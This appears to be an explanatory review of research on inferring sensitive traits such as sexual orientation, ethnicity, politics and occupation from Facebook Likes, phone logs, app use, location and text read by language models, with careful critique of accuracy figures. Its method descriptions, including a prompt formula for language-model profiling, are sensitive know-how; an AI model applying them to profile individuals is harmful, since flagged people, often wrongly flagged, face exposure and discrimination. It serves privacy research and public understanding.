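# Inferring Sensitive Personal Attributes from Everyday Data: From Facebook Likes and Phone Records to General-Purpose AI Models

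## How can ordinary data reveal what a person never said?

Attribute inference is the practice of estimating a fact about a person, such as ethnicity or occupation, from data that does not state it. The data is usually a digital trace, a record left as a by-product of using a device or service, such as a Facebook "Like", a call log or a location ping. The practice is older than social media. Psychologists had long judged personality from writing samples and the look of people's bedrooms and offices, and by 1999 computer scientists were estimating the demographics of anonymous web users from their browsing. In the early 2010s, the records grew large enough for researchers to try to infer traits that many people keep private. More recently, language models, which are general-purpose AI systems trained on large amounts of text, have begun to make such guesses from ordinary writing and conversation.

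Disclosed data is what a person states, such as a birthday on a profile or a party membership on a form, while inferred data is what someone else concludes from other data. An inference may be wrong, and the person it concerns may never hear of it. Many inferences are trivial, but some concern sensitive attributes, which are personal facts, such as ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, whose exposure can do serious harm.

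Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, distinguished what a record contains from what someone can predict from it. They gave the example of a large American retailer that had used customers' purchases to predict which women were pregnant and send them well-timed offers. Vouchers for prenatal vitamins may be welcome in some households, but in others they could reveal an unmarried woman's pregnancy to a family that will not accept it, or suggest a pregnancy that does not exist. A wrong guess is also dangerous, even though it reveals no secret.

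Their own four-page study of Facebook Likes became the standard reference on the subject. Its method is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### From a list of Likes to a prediction

The volunteers were 58,466 people in the United States who had used myPersonality, a Facebook app that collected psychological test scores along with profile details and Likes. A Like is a click of approval on a page, a photo or a friend's post, and at the time Likes were public by default. The median volunteer had 68 Likes, but a minority with many more raised the average to 170.

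Kosinski and colleagues first arranged the data in a matrix with a row for each of the 58,466 users and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell is 1 if the user had clicked that Like and 0 otherwise. About 10 million of the roughly 3.3 billion cells, or 0.3%, are 1.

A regression with 55,814 inputs, nearly all of them zero for any given person, would tend to fit coincidences in the sample. The researchers therefore compressed the matrix of Likes, L, by singular-value decomposition, which rewrites it as a product of three matrices, L = UΣVᵀ. Each column of V is a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together. For example, fans of one rapper may also like several others. Σ gives the weight of each pattern in the data, and U gives each user's position on each pattern. The researchers kept the 100 patterns with the largest weights, which reduced each person's row of zeros and ones to 100 numbers.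 They kept only 30 patterns for sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, for which fewer volunteers had supplied an answer.

Those numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀, then went into a regression:

score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

For a quantity such as age, linear regression uses the score as the prediction. For a two-way attribute such as male or female, logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). To fit the α and the βs, researchers need people whose true answers they already know, and they should test the fit on other people. In 10-fold cross-validation, they split the labelled users into ten parts, fit the regression on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until they have predicted every part, so each person's prediction comes from a regression fitted without that person's answer.

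Obvious clues contributed little to the predictions, because fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had explicitly gay-related Likes, such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage". The predictions relied instead on more popular Likes, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives", each only moderately associated with being gay. Some of the associations have no apparent explanation. "Thunderstorms", "Science" and "Curly Fries" were among the best predictors of a high intelligence score.

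Weak clues can be informative together because each one multiplies the odds. Suppose that 4.3% of men in some population are gay, odds of about 1 to 22, and that a certain Like is twice as common among gay men as among other men. One such Like raises the probability from 4.3% to about 8%. Five of them, if independent, would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to 59%.

Real Likes are far from independent, so Liking a fifth pop singer adds less information than Liking the first did. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, measured how much accuracy is lost by ignoring this overlap. They reran the study on a larger set of myPersonality users and compared Kosinski's method with naive Bayes, a simpler technique that treats every Like as separate evidence and so counts correlated Likes several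 times. For predicting male sexual orientation, naive Bayes scored 0.78 and Kosinski's method 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Kosinski and colleagues tested how much data a prediction needs. In a subsample of 500 users who each had at least 300 Likes, they fitted models on random selections of 1 to 300 Likes. Predictions from a single random Like were somewhat better than chance, and each additional Like improved them by less than the one before.

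Other people's data can be used to guess the attributes of someone who has said nothing and clicked on nothing online. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies, including several that inferred sexual orientation from a person's friends, on the principle that people befriend others like themselves. Their predictions scored around 0.80 on the same scale. Two of these studies, on the defunct network Friendster, looked at people who had no account and found that inference about them became easier as the network grew and its members disclosed more.

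### What "95% of cases" means

Kosinski and colleagues write that their model distinguished African Americans from white Americans "in 95% of cases". This figure is an AUC (area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve) of 0.95. It means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the model gives the higher score to the member of the group it is trying to identify 95 times in 100. It does not mean that the model put 95 out of 100 people in the right group, as most readers will assume. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

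The main results on this measure were 0.95 for ethnicity, 0.93 for gender, 0.88 for male sexual orientation, 0.85 for Democrat versus Republican, 0.82 for Christian versus Muslim and 0.75 for female sexual orientation. Relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs and cigarettes fell between 0.65 and 0.73. The authors suggest that relationship status is hard to predict because it changes, while Likes pile up over years. The lowest figure was 0.60, for whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user turned 21.

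Unlike plain accuracy, which is the share of people a model classifies correctly, AUC does not depend on how common each group is. Only 4.3% of the men in the study were labeled gay, so a model that classified every man as heterosexual, without using any Likes, would be right 95.7% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* (2017), a later study of web and app use, gives this as the reason for preferring AUC when groups are very unequal in size.

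Two reports of these results mistook accuracy at comparing a pair of people for accuracy at classifying one person. The University of Cambridge announced that the models were "88% accurate for determining male sexuality", and the Wilson Quarterly (2013) took the 0.60 for parental separation to mean that the researchers had failed 40% of the time. In the paired test for male sexuality, the tester already knows that exactly one of the two men is gay. An employer, government or neighbour trying to classify one man has neither that knowledge nor a second man to compare him with.

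The parental-separation result was well clear of chance in a sample of 766 people, but it is close to worthless as information about a particular person. The AUC was 0.60. If the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the two curves are equally wide, a cut-off midway between them classifies about 57% of people correctly. But 56% of the volunteers in that sample had parents who stayed together, so guessing "together" every time would do almost as well. Kosinski told Stanford News, in *Stanford scholar finds social media reveals much about the human condition*, that this was among the findings that most surprised him, and that he doubted his methods and reran the analysis several times. His surprise is reasonable, because it is odd that any trace of a childhood event should show up in Likes.

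For numerical attributes, the study reports the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for age was 0.75, which reduces the typical error in predicting a volunteer's age from 10 years (the standard deviation of the volunteers' ages) to about 6.6. The correlation was 0.52 for the density of a user's friendship network and 0.47 for its size. Among psychological traits, openness to experience had the highest correlation at 0.43, followed by extraversion at 0.40 and intelligence at 0.39. The other personality traits and satisfaction with life had correlations between 0.17 and 0.30.

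Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of computing methods in psychology, does this for a correlation of 0.40 and gets 16%. A prediction with that correlation narrows the spread of errors by only about 8% compared with guessing the average for everybody. The original study presents its result for openness more favorably, comparing the correlation of 0.43 with 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores when they took the questionnaire twice. It concludes that Likes reveal roughly as much about openness as the test does. That is true of this test, but it had only 20 questions for five traits, and a correlation of 0.50 between two sittings is a low standard to match.

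### From a score to a flagged person

Anyone acting on the scores must choose a threshold and flag everyone above it. The results can then be described by precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall (called sensitivity in medicine), the share of true cases that are flagged. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the attribute, which AUC does not account for.

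Kosinski's figures for men are an AUC of 0.88 and a base rate of 4.3%. If we again assume two bell curves of equal width, then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives d = 1.66. A threshold midway between the centres is 0.83 standard deviations from each, so 79.7% of gay men fall above it and 79.7% of other men fall below it.

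Among 10,000 men, about 430 carry the label gay and 9,570 do not. The threshold correctly flags 79.7% of the 430, or 343 men, and wrongly flags 20.3% of the 9,570, or 1,943 men. Of the 2,286 men flagged, 343 are labeled gay, so precision is 15%. The model is wrong about 17 of every 20 men it flags, though many newspaper readers would have called it 88% accurate.

A stricter threshold makes each flag more trustworthy and misses more people:

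| Share of other men wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.3% | 343 | 1,943 | 15% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 218 | 479 | 31% | 51% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 109 | 96 | 53% | 25% | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 10 | 77% | 8% | 0.14 |

The last column, F1, combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are. The bottom row is the least reliable because it depends on the shape of the curves far out in their tails, where real scores often depart from the normal distribution. Still, someone who wants to be fairly sure of each name can generally identify only a small part of the group, because finding most of it means also naming many people outside it.

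Data from Chen and colleagues suggest that the bell-curve assumption is reasonable for Likes. They took the top-scoring tenth of users for each trait, since advertisers commonly target a top slice like this, and calculated how many Likes a user would have to hide to drop out of it. For male homosexuality, the average was 5.65 Likes across everyone in the slice, 10.94 for the men flagged correctly and 3.16 for those flagged incorrectly. These averages imply that about 32% of the flags were correct. The bell-curve arithmetic predicts 28%, given the sample's base rate of 4.6% and AUC of 0.89, so it slightly underestimates the share of correct flags. Still, about two in three of the highest-scoring men did not carry the label.

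The same calculation gives a very different result for political party. The AUC for being a Democrat was also 0.89, yet about 99% of people in the top tenth of scores were Democrats. Nearly 60% of that sample were Democrats, so even a randomly chosen tenth would have been mostly Democrats. For lesbians, with a base rate of 2.7% and an AUC of 0.73, only about 9% of those flagged in the top tenth were correctly identified.

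Whether 32% is good depends on the use. It is excellent for an advertiser, because a campaign aimed at the top tenth reaches gay men at seven times the rate of one aimed at random, and a wasted advertisement costs almost nothing. If an official used the same predictions to draw up a list of names, most of the list would be wrong, but the people on it may still suffer. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or life.

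### Scores for models that answer in words

Language models can guess attributes zero-shot, meaning from an instruction alone, with no labelled examples of the task. Kosinski's regressions, by contrast, had to be fitted separately for each attribute, using data from hundreds or thousands of people whose answers were known.

A language model also tends to give an answer, whereas a regression gives a score, so researchers often report top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first guess is right. If a model names three possible home cities, its response counts as correct only if the right one comes first. Like any accuracy figure, top-1 accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

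Studies also often report weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each class in proportion to the size of the class, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighting can hide failure on a small group. In the example of the 10,000 men, the threshold midway between the curves has an F1 of 0.25 for gay men and 0.88 for the others, which gives a weighted F1 of 0.86. A rule that labels every man heterosexual scores higher, at 0.94, even though it never identifies a gay man and so has an F1 of 0 for that group. When the attribute of interest is rare, the precision and recall for the group that has it are more informative.

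### Later tests of the result

Chen and colleagues had records on 164,883 Americans and largely reproduced the original figures. Theodoridis, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris (2015), in *Assessing the Reliability of Facebook User Profiling*, used smaller groups of users, discarded pages with few Likes before fitting their models, and got somewhat lower values for sexual orientation. Both teams used myPersonality data, so they tested Kosinski's analysis but not whether it would hold for people who had never installed the app.

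*Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* comes closer to an independent test. Its 7,633 participants were recruited to resemble the American population, though Black and Hispanic Americans were still under-represented. They answered a questionnaire about themselves and, for a month, shared either the web domains they visited on a computer or their phone's browsing and app use. Domains give limited detail, since they show that someone visited an encyclopedia but not which article they opened. The AUCs from the four studies compare as follows.

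| Attribute | Kosinski and colleagues, Likes | Chen and colleagues, Likes | Theodoridis and colleagues, Likes | *Predicting Demographics…*, web and app use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.95 | – | – | 0.77 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.92 | – | 0.90 |
| Male sexual orientation | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 | – |
| Political party | 0.85 | 0.89 | – | 0.70 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | – |
| Smoking | 0.73 | 0.79 | – | 0.64 |
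| Relationship or marital status | 0.65–0.73 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Parents' separation | 0.60 | – | – | – |

Across these studies, predictions are accurate for gender and mediocre for relationship status. Accuracy for ethnicity and party drops a good deal when the sample and the kind of data change, though it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the poorer data and how much from the broader sample. Results for politics varied even on Facebook. Kosinski and colleagues describe their political sample as liberals and conservatives but report the result for Democrats and Republicans, and Theodoridis and colleagues got 0.77 when they separated liberals from conservatives. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* cites a 2015 study of Facebook users by Youyou and colleagues, with 0.63 for political orientation. Neither reanalysis of the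 Likes data covered the ethnicity figure of 0.95, probably the most quoted number in Kosinski and colleagues' paper.

Theodoridis and colleagues also tested whether an average score hides people for whom the method hardly works. They trained 25 models, each on a random 80% of the training users, and had each model classify every user in a separate test group. On sexual orientation, all 25 agreed for 70.5% of the test users, and the AUC for those users was 0.91. For another 11.8%, the vote split 18 to 7 or closer, and the AUC was 0.57, little better than chance. That second group had fewer than 30 people, so the exact value is uncertain, but the same pattern appeared when the models distinguished single from married users. There the test group was three times as large, and the AUC for close votes was 0.53. A company could reduce errors by drawing no conclusion about people on whom its models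 split, as Theodoridis and colleagues recommend.

### Whose answers the study had

The volunteers were young, with an average age of 25.6, and 62% of them were women. They had also chosen to use an app that collected psychological tests, which sets them apart from the average Facebook user. Some of the labelled groups were small, with 856 people for drug use and 766 for parental separation.

The researchers assigned ethnicity to 7,000 randomly chosen users by looking at their profile pictures, without asking the volunteers themselves. The 0.95 therefore measures how well Likes predict the way a person looked to a stranger in a photograph. That may usually match what the person would say, but it may not for people of mixed or ambiguous background. The comparison also covers only the 73% whom the researchers classed as white and the 14% they classed as African American. It leaves out the remaining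 13%, of every other origin, who could not be excluded when predicting ethnicity in a real population.

The study took its labels for sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field of the Facebook profile, which matters for the claim that Likes expose what people have not said. It labelled a man gay if he listed only men and heterosexual if he listed women, with no category for bisexual people. Every man labelled gay had therefore disclosed it in a profile field that the regression did not receive as input, though his Likes rarely made it explicit. A gay man who kept this off his profile would either be missing from the sample or, if he listed women, be labelled heterosexual. If the model gave a high score to a gay man labelled heterosexual, the study would count that as an error.

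The finding that Likes predict sexual orientation among men who are open about it is solid. Applying it to men who hide their orientation is an extrapolation, and the predictions may be less accurate for them because they may also avoid Likes that would reveal it. Kosinski and colleagues argue that avoiding explicitly gay content may not be enough, and the popularity of the less obvious clues supports their argument. However, the data cannot show how accurate the predictions would be for these men.

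Research on politics suggests that accuracy can drop sharply when people haven't declared their views. Hinds and Joinson describe an experiment in which Cohen and Ruths collected three groups of Twitter accounts: American politicians, users who stated their political orientation in their profile, and users who often mentioned politics but never declared a side, whose leaning human readers had to infer. Classifiers got the politicians right 91% of the time, the declared users 84%, and the undeclared users 68%. Most earlier studies had used people who declared their orientation, so their figures were for easier cases. In another study, people placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, and accuracy was only 22% to 27%, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

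Hinds and Joinson also complain that many of the 327 studies report accuracy without recall or a full count of right and wrong classifications. Readers of those studies cannot do the base-rate calculation.

Kosinski and colleagues write that other attributes should also be predictable with suitable training data. Occupation is an obvious candidate, but they did not test it. For income, the closest attribute to occupation, *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* reports a correlation of 0.27 between actual income and income predicted from Likes. Predictions from the same people's status updates reached 0.41, and adding Likes raised that only to 0.43, so Likes added little information that the updates lacked. Hinds and Joinson found 22 studies that tried to predict occupation. Ten used Twitter, eight used smartphone records, and none used Likes.

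## How much do app use, calls and location reveal?

Two years before the study of Facebook Likes, Altshuler, Aharony and colleagues (2011) reported results that bear on whether phone data predicts ethnicity, relationship status and occupation, in *Incremental Learning with Accuracy Prediction of Social and Individual Properties*. Their tests were much narrower than the common claim that phone data predicts all three.

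### A community of couples near MIT

The participants were 140 adults in a housing community next to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All the residents were couples with at least one partner affiliated with the university, and about half had children. Between March 2010 and June 2011, the participants carried Android phones with software that logged calls, texts, apps, wifi networks and nearby Bluetooth devices. The software scrambled phone numbers and message text, so the researchers could see how often two people texted but not what they wrote.

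For their first method, Altshuler and colleagues reduced each person's log to 32 numbers, most of them simple counts. They counted calls made, received and missed, minutes of talk, texts sent and received, different people called or texted, web searches, bookmarks, apps installed and removed, alarms set and presses of the snooze button. The only location data were the numbers of different cell towers and wifi networks the phone had detected, which indicate roughly how many places a person visited but not which ones. The researchers trained five standard classification algorithms on the 32 numbers and tested them by 10-fold cross-validation.

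| Attribute | People with a known answer | AUC | Most useful features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has children | 63 | 0.80 | Missed calls, apps installed, alarms |
| From the US or abroad | 86 | 0.73 | Texts sent and received |
| Gender | 103 | 0.64 | Web searches, alarms |
| Student or not | 88 | 0.64 in the paper's text, 0.61 in its table | Not given |
| Aged 30 or over | 80 | 0.59 | Web searches, calls |

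"Occupation" in this study means only whether a person was a student, as almost half of the 88 people were. With so few people, the result is hard to distinguish from chance. The standard formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives a 95% range of about 0.52 to 0.75 for the figure in the text, and 0.49 to 0.72 for the one in the table. These estimates may also be too high, because the paper reports different algorithms for different attributes, presumably whichever did best, and choosing the best of five in a small sample inflates the result.

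The figure for children is more convincing. If about half of the 63 people were parents, its range is roughly 0.69 to 0.91, and the pattern makes sense, since parents missed more calls and had fewer apps. For origin, the main clue was that people born abroad texted less than Americans did. Many foreigners in university housing are international students and their spouses, so this clue may not work for immigrants elsewhere. National origin also differs from ethnicity, for which the researchers used their second method.

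### Guessing from contacts

The second method uses a person's contacts to find their partner. Altshuler and colleagues built a network from Bluetooth scans taken in November 2010. The more often two people's phones came near each other, the stronger their link. The researchers guessed that each person's partner was whoever had the strongest link to that person. This rule needs no training data, and it found 44 of 67 couples (65.6%), whereas a random pick from the other participants would be right less than 1% of the time. Some misses probably occurred because people left their phones on a desk or at home, since the paper cites research showing that people carry their phones much less than they think.

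However, this result does not show whether phone data can distinguish single people from people in couples. Everyone in the community had a partner, so the rule only had to pick out which person it was. For a single person, it would still name someone, perhaps a flatmate or a close colleague.

For ethnicity, the researchers used a network of text messages collected over 65 weeks. They split it into 13 groups with the Louvain algorithm, a standard way of finding clusters whose members are more closely connected to each other than to outsiders. Where they didn't know a member's ethnicity, they guessed that it matched the majority of the group's members whose ethnicity they did know. In a group of ten with five known Asian members and one known white member, they would guess that the other four were Asian. Their guesses were right for 77 of 128 people, or 60%.

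The 60% figure is hard to judge because the paper does not report the size of the largest ethnic group or how many people's ethnicity the researchers had to know at the start. If the largest group made up 55% of the participants, guessing that group for everyone would do nearly as well. Still, the result suggests that people in this community tended to text others of their own ethnicity. If so, friends who disclose their ethnicity can reveal that of someone who has not.

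To use this method, an organization must already know the attribute being predicted for many other people. In *Modeling the Temporal Nature of Human Behavior for Demographics Prediction*, Felbo, Sundsøy and colleagues (2015) consider the method impractical in most countries because a researcher with phone records would have to collect that information by survey. A social network can get it from the profiles its users fill in.

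### How accuracy grows with time

Altshuler and colleagues were mainly interested in how accuracy improves as data accumulates, and they call their classifiers "mostly illustrative". They ran each method on one day of data, then on two, and so on through November 2010, except for ethnicity, where they added a week at a time. To the results they fitted a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that researchers also use for the growth of tumours:

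accuracy after time t = a × e^(b × e^(ct))

Here b and c are negative. As t grows, e^(ct) shrinks towards zero and the whole expression approaches a, which is therefore the ceiling. The constant b determines how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and c how quickly it climbs. The fitted constants imply these values:

| Attribute | Measure | After the first day or week | Ceiling | Time to come within 0.01 of the ceiling |
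|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the US or abroad | AUC | 0.57 | 0.80 | 25 days |
| Student or not | AUC | 0.50 | 0.69 | 53 days |
| Partner | Share identified | 0.33 | 0.66 | 33 days |
| Ethnicity | Share correct | 0.09 | 0.68 | 100 weeks |

If the curves are right, one day of Bluetooth data is enough to identify a third of the partners, and observing anyone for more than two months barely improves the predictions, except for ethnicity. The ethnicity curve is the least reliable. It fits its data most loosely, and only 55 of the 140 participants had joined before September 2010, so some of the rise probably comes from new people entering the network rather than from longer observation. The curve for origin reaches about 0.80 by the end of November, but the paper reports an AUC of 0.73 for origin and does not explain the difference.

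These ceilings apply to one method and one set of features. Better data could reveal more about the same people. For example, the 32 features include how many apps a person installed but not which ones, and extra time would not supply that information.

### Which apps a person uses

*You Are What Apps You Use* (Malmi and Weber, 2016) used data that included the names of apps. The 3,760 participants belonged to a paid American research panel, and a meter on their Android phones recorded every app they opened during one month of 2015. The average person used 83 of the 8,840 apps in the data. As in the matrix of Likes, Malmi and Weber marked each app 1 if a person had used it and 0 if not, then fitted a logistic regression directly to the full list. They made the two classes for each attribute equal in size, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

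| Attribute | Classes | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male or female | 82.3% | 0.90 |
| Age | 18–32 or 33 and over | 77.1% | 0.85 |
| Race | White or non-white | 72.7% | 0.80 |
| Marital status | Married or single | 72.5% | 0.79 |
| Children | None or at least one | 63.5% | 0.69 |
| Household income | Up to $40,000 or more | 60.3% | 0.65 |

This is much better evidence on ethnicity than the network of texts, because the sample is larger and guessing a person's ethnicity with the trained model doesn't require anyone else's. But it only separates white people from everyone else. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017), the study of web and app use from the previous section, tried the harder task of distinguishing Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans, and got an AUC of 0.74 from phone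 data. The messaging apps WeChat and Line were among the most useful clues for Asian Americans, as was WhatsApp for Hispanic Americans. People may choose these apps because their relatives use them, which would make an app list partly a record of contacts.

The evidence on marital status is less settled. Malmi and Weber's model relied heavily on dating apps. Of the 69 OkCupid users, 98% were single, as were 85% of the 219 Tinder users, so about 33 Tinder users were married. Kalimeri and colleagues, whose sample also included divorced people and unmarried couples, scored no higher than 0.67 with any of their data. In predicting whether someone had children, they scored 0.72 and Malmi and Weber scored 0.69, so the 0.80 from 63 residents near MIT was probably due in part to luck or to something peculiar to that community.

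Some apps almost disclose an attribute outright. Period trackers were among the best predictors of being female, and Grindr, listed in the data as a gay chat and dating app, was among the best predictors of being male. Malmi and Weber did not try to predict sexual orientation, but someone who sees Grindr in a list of apps could suspect it without a model. Such explicit clues were rare among Likes.

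Rare apps make predictions a good deal more accurate. When Malmi and Weber kept only the 125 apps that at least a tenth of the panel used, accuracy for gender fell from 82.3% to 73.6%. When they replaced app names with the number of apps in each store category, accuracy was 74.6%. The counts in the MIT study kept even less of this detail, which may be one reason its AUC for gender was only 0.64.

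Another likely reason is the number of people studied. Malmi and Weber drew random samples of 174 users from their panel, trained on half of each sample, and predicted gender with an average accuracy of 68%. Results from about 100 participants are therefore a poor guide to what a company with a million labelled users could do.

More data about each person improves accuracy only up to a point. Averaged over all six attributes, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points between people with 20 apps and people with 100, then began to fall. People with more than 150 apps were harder to classify than people with 50 to 150. Perhaps people who try many apps have less distinctive lists, though Malmi and Weber did not test this. In the browsing data of Kalimeri and colleagues, accuracy mostly levelled off once the model had a person's 40 most visited sites.

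### What calls and texts show

Phone companies hold call records for everyone who calls or texts, on any kind of phone. Felbo and colleagues obtained 14 weeks of these records for about 150,000 people in a Western European country. For each person and week, they tabulated calls, texts, minutes and contacts by hour and weekday, without using location, and trained a neural network on the tables. Their best version correctly predicted gender for 79.7% of people in the test group, compared with 56.3% for always guessing the more common gender. It predicted the correct age group, out of three, for 63.1%, compared with 35.7% for always guessing the most common one.

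Much of the information was in the timing. When the researchers shuffled the hours in the tables, the accuracy of a simpler version of the network in predicting gender fell from 78.3% to 70.4%. In the week that the network most confidently classified as a man's, outgoing contacts were concentrated between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on workdays, which suggests that the network was partly detecting working hours.

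In a table of earlier studies, Kalimeri and colleagues list these results, 79.7% and 63%, as AUCs. They are accuracies, and reading them as AUCs makes them look weaker than they are. Assuming two equal bell curves, as in the earlier example about male sexual orientation, 79.7% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88. For age, guessing would be right about a third of the time, not half. The table also credits a 2012 study by Ying and colleagues with a figure of 79% for marital status from smartphone call logs. That would be the best evidence that call logs reveal relationship status, but the table is a poor source for it because it mixes two measures.

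### Occupation in South Asia

In *Estimating individual employment status using mobile phone network data*, Sundsøy, Bjelland and colleagues (2016) ran the largest test of predicting occupation. They matched six months of phone logs for 76,000 people in a low-income South Asian country with a household survey that put the head of each household into one of 18 categories, including retired and unemployed. From the logs they calculated 160 features describing airtime spending, movement, contacts and the phone itself. They then trained a separate model for each category to predict whether a person belonged to it.

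The average accuracy was 67.5%, ranging from 61.9% for skilled workers to 73.5% for clerks. The model for unemployment identified 67% of the unemployed and correctly classified 70.4% of everyone else. At the base rate of 2.1%, 210 of every 10,000 people would be unemployed, and the model would flag 141 of them along with about 2,900 others. Fewer than 5% of the people flagged would be unemployed, a little over twice the base rate. Sundsøy and colleagues call this result 30 times better than random, apparently because about 70% is some 30 times the base rate, but those two numbers measure different things.

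Running all 18 models on someone would also not reliably identify their job. For a rare occupation, a model's accuracy is nearly the same as the share of people outside that occupation whom it correctly rejects, so an average accuracy of 67.5% means that the models wrongly accept about a third of those people on average. Together, the 18 models would typically assign someone five or six wrong occupations.

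The clues reflect a mixture of work, wealth and neighbourhood. The location of a person's most-used cell tower was among the top predictors for many categories, and the researchers suggest that it may help predict unemployment by identifying slums and other poor areas. Clerks travelled little, and students stood out by their texting and mobile internet use. Handset width was the best predictor of being retired, because older people in that country tended to own older, smaller phones. Sundsøy and colleagues point out that Scandinavian companies market large handsets to the elderly, so a model that had learned this clue could misclassify people there.

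Call records seem to be better at revealing wealth. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study by Blumenstock and colleagues that combined records from Rwanda's largest phone operator with a telephone survey. Predicted and actual wealth had a correlation of 0.68, which narrows the spread of errors by about 27% compared with guessing the average for everyone. This correlation is well above the 0.27 for income predicted from Likes, although wealth and income are different measures and the populations are very different.

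*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) compares such models across four countries. Records of calls and texts alone predicted well-being almost as accurately as all the available phone data, and lasting poverty was easier to predict than temporary hardship. Accuracy depended mostly on how much people in the population differed from one another. Similarity among residents may also have reduced accuracy in the MIT community, where everyone lived in the same housing and had a tie to the same university.

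### What location adds

Recent work on location gives a more modest picture. Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, used travel surveys of about 16,600 people in the Seattle region. The surveys recorded the purpose of each trip, the means of transport and who came along. A raw location record lacks these details, and software would have to infer them with some error, so the results are probably better than the same models would achieve on phone data. The researchers tested several kinds of model in two ways, first on a random fifth of the people and then on the 2023 survey after training on those of 2017 and 2019. The best AUCs were:

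| Attribute | Random test group | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children in the household | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Age group | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Household income | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Gender | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The result for age is less impressive than it looks, because the age groups start at 0 to 11 and part of the task was to tell schoolchildren from adults. Children are easy to detect because their travel includes school runs and shared car trips. For income, the best accuracy on the 2023 survey was 58.8%. Putting everyone in the top bracket would have done just as well, since 58.8% of the people in that survey lived in households with at least $100,000 a year. Uğurel and colleagues describe the links between travel and personal attributes as "often weak, noisy, and highly context dependent".

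Occupation is even harder to predict. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026), which is mainly about predicting where people will go next, also tried to infer personal attributes from people's movements. The AUC was 0.71 for having an above-median income but only 0.55 to 0.56 for gender, age group and white-collar work, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

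### How much of the claim survives

Ethnicity has the best support of the three attributes in the common claim, provided that "phone data" means the names of apps. Two American studies with thousands of participants found a moderately strong signal in app names. The evidence from calls and texts is weak because it comes from one community and depends on knowing the ethnicity of other people in the network. Felbo and colleagues had far more call records but tested only age and gender.

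A person's apps predicted whether they were married or single moderately well in one study and less well in another. Bluetooth logs are good for identifying someone's partner, but the evidence comes from 67 couples who lived together, and an observer would need logs from both partners' phones or at least a way to recognize the second phone.

The evidence is weakest for occupation. Phone logs contain some information about it, perhaps enough to compare districts of a city, but no study here could reliably identify an individual's job. Phone data are better at revealing traits that the common claim leaves out. App use reveals gender and age clearly, call times reveal them fairly clearly, and call records show lasting differences in wealth where the population is varied enough.

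## How does a language model guess personal attributes from text?

A language model can guess personal attributes without labelled examples because it learned the relevant associations from its training text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an online comment about commuting. The writer complains about a nasty intersection and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand side of the road, and drivers associate it mainly with Melbourne. OpenAI's GPT-4 guessed Melbourne and gave the hook turn as its reason.

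During training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Text about hook turns often mentions Melbourne, so a model that predicts such text well has to link the two. It learns links between dialect and region, or between life events and age, in the same way. Staab and colleagues illustrate this with examples they invented to resemble real comments without exposing anyone. A rant about hawker centres with words like "leh" points to Singapore. Someone who watched the 1969 moon landing at age six was born around 1963. A Swiss student who had to complete "RS" before university is probably a man, because RS is the army's recruit school and only men have to attend.

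A model could invent its stated reasons after guessing, so researchers have tested whether the clues it cites matter. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on the later model GPT-4o that cites the posts behind each guess. For real users of Reddit, a site made up of topic forums, it typically cited about 3% of a person's posts. From the cited posts alone, the model got age or sex right 51.9% of the time, against 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Staab and colleagues also checked whether models were recalling comments from their training data, by giving several models the openings of 720 comments and asking for the rest. The close matches were nearly all well-known jokes and web addresses.

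### The procedure

Let *t* be the text that a person *u* has written. Whoever wants the guesses puts *t* inside a fixed prompt:

P(t) = prefix + F(t) + suffix

F only formats the text, for example by putting a date before each comment. The model M returns a list of attributes, each with a guessed value:

M(P(t)) = {(a₁, v₁), (a₂, v₂), …, (aₖ, vₖ)}

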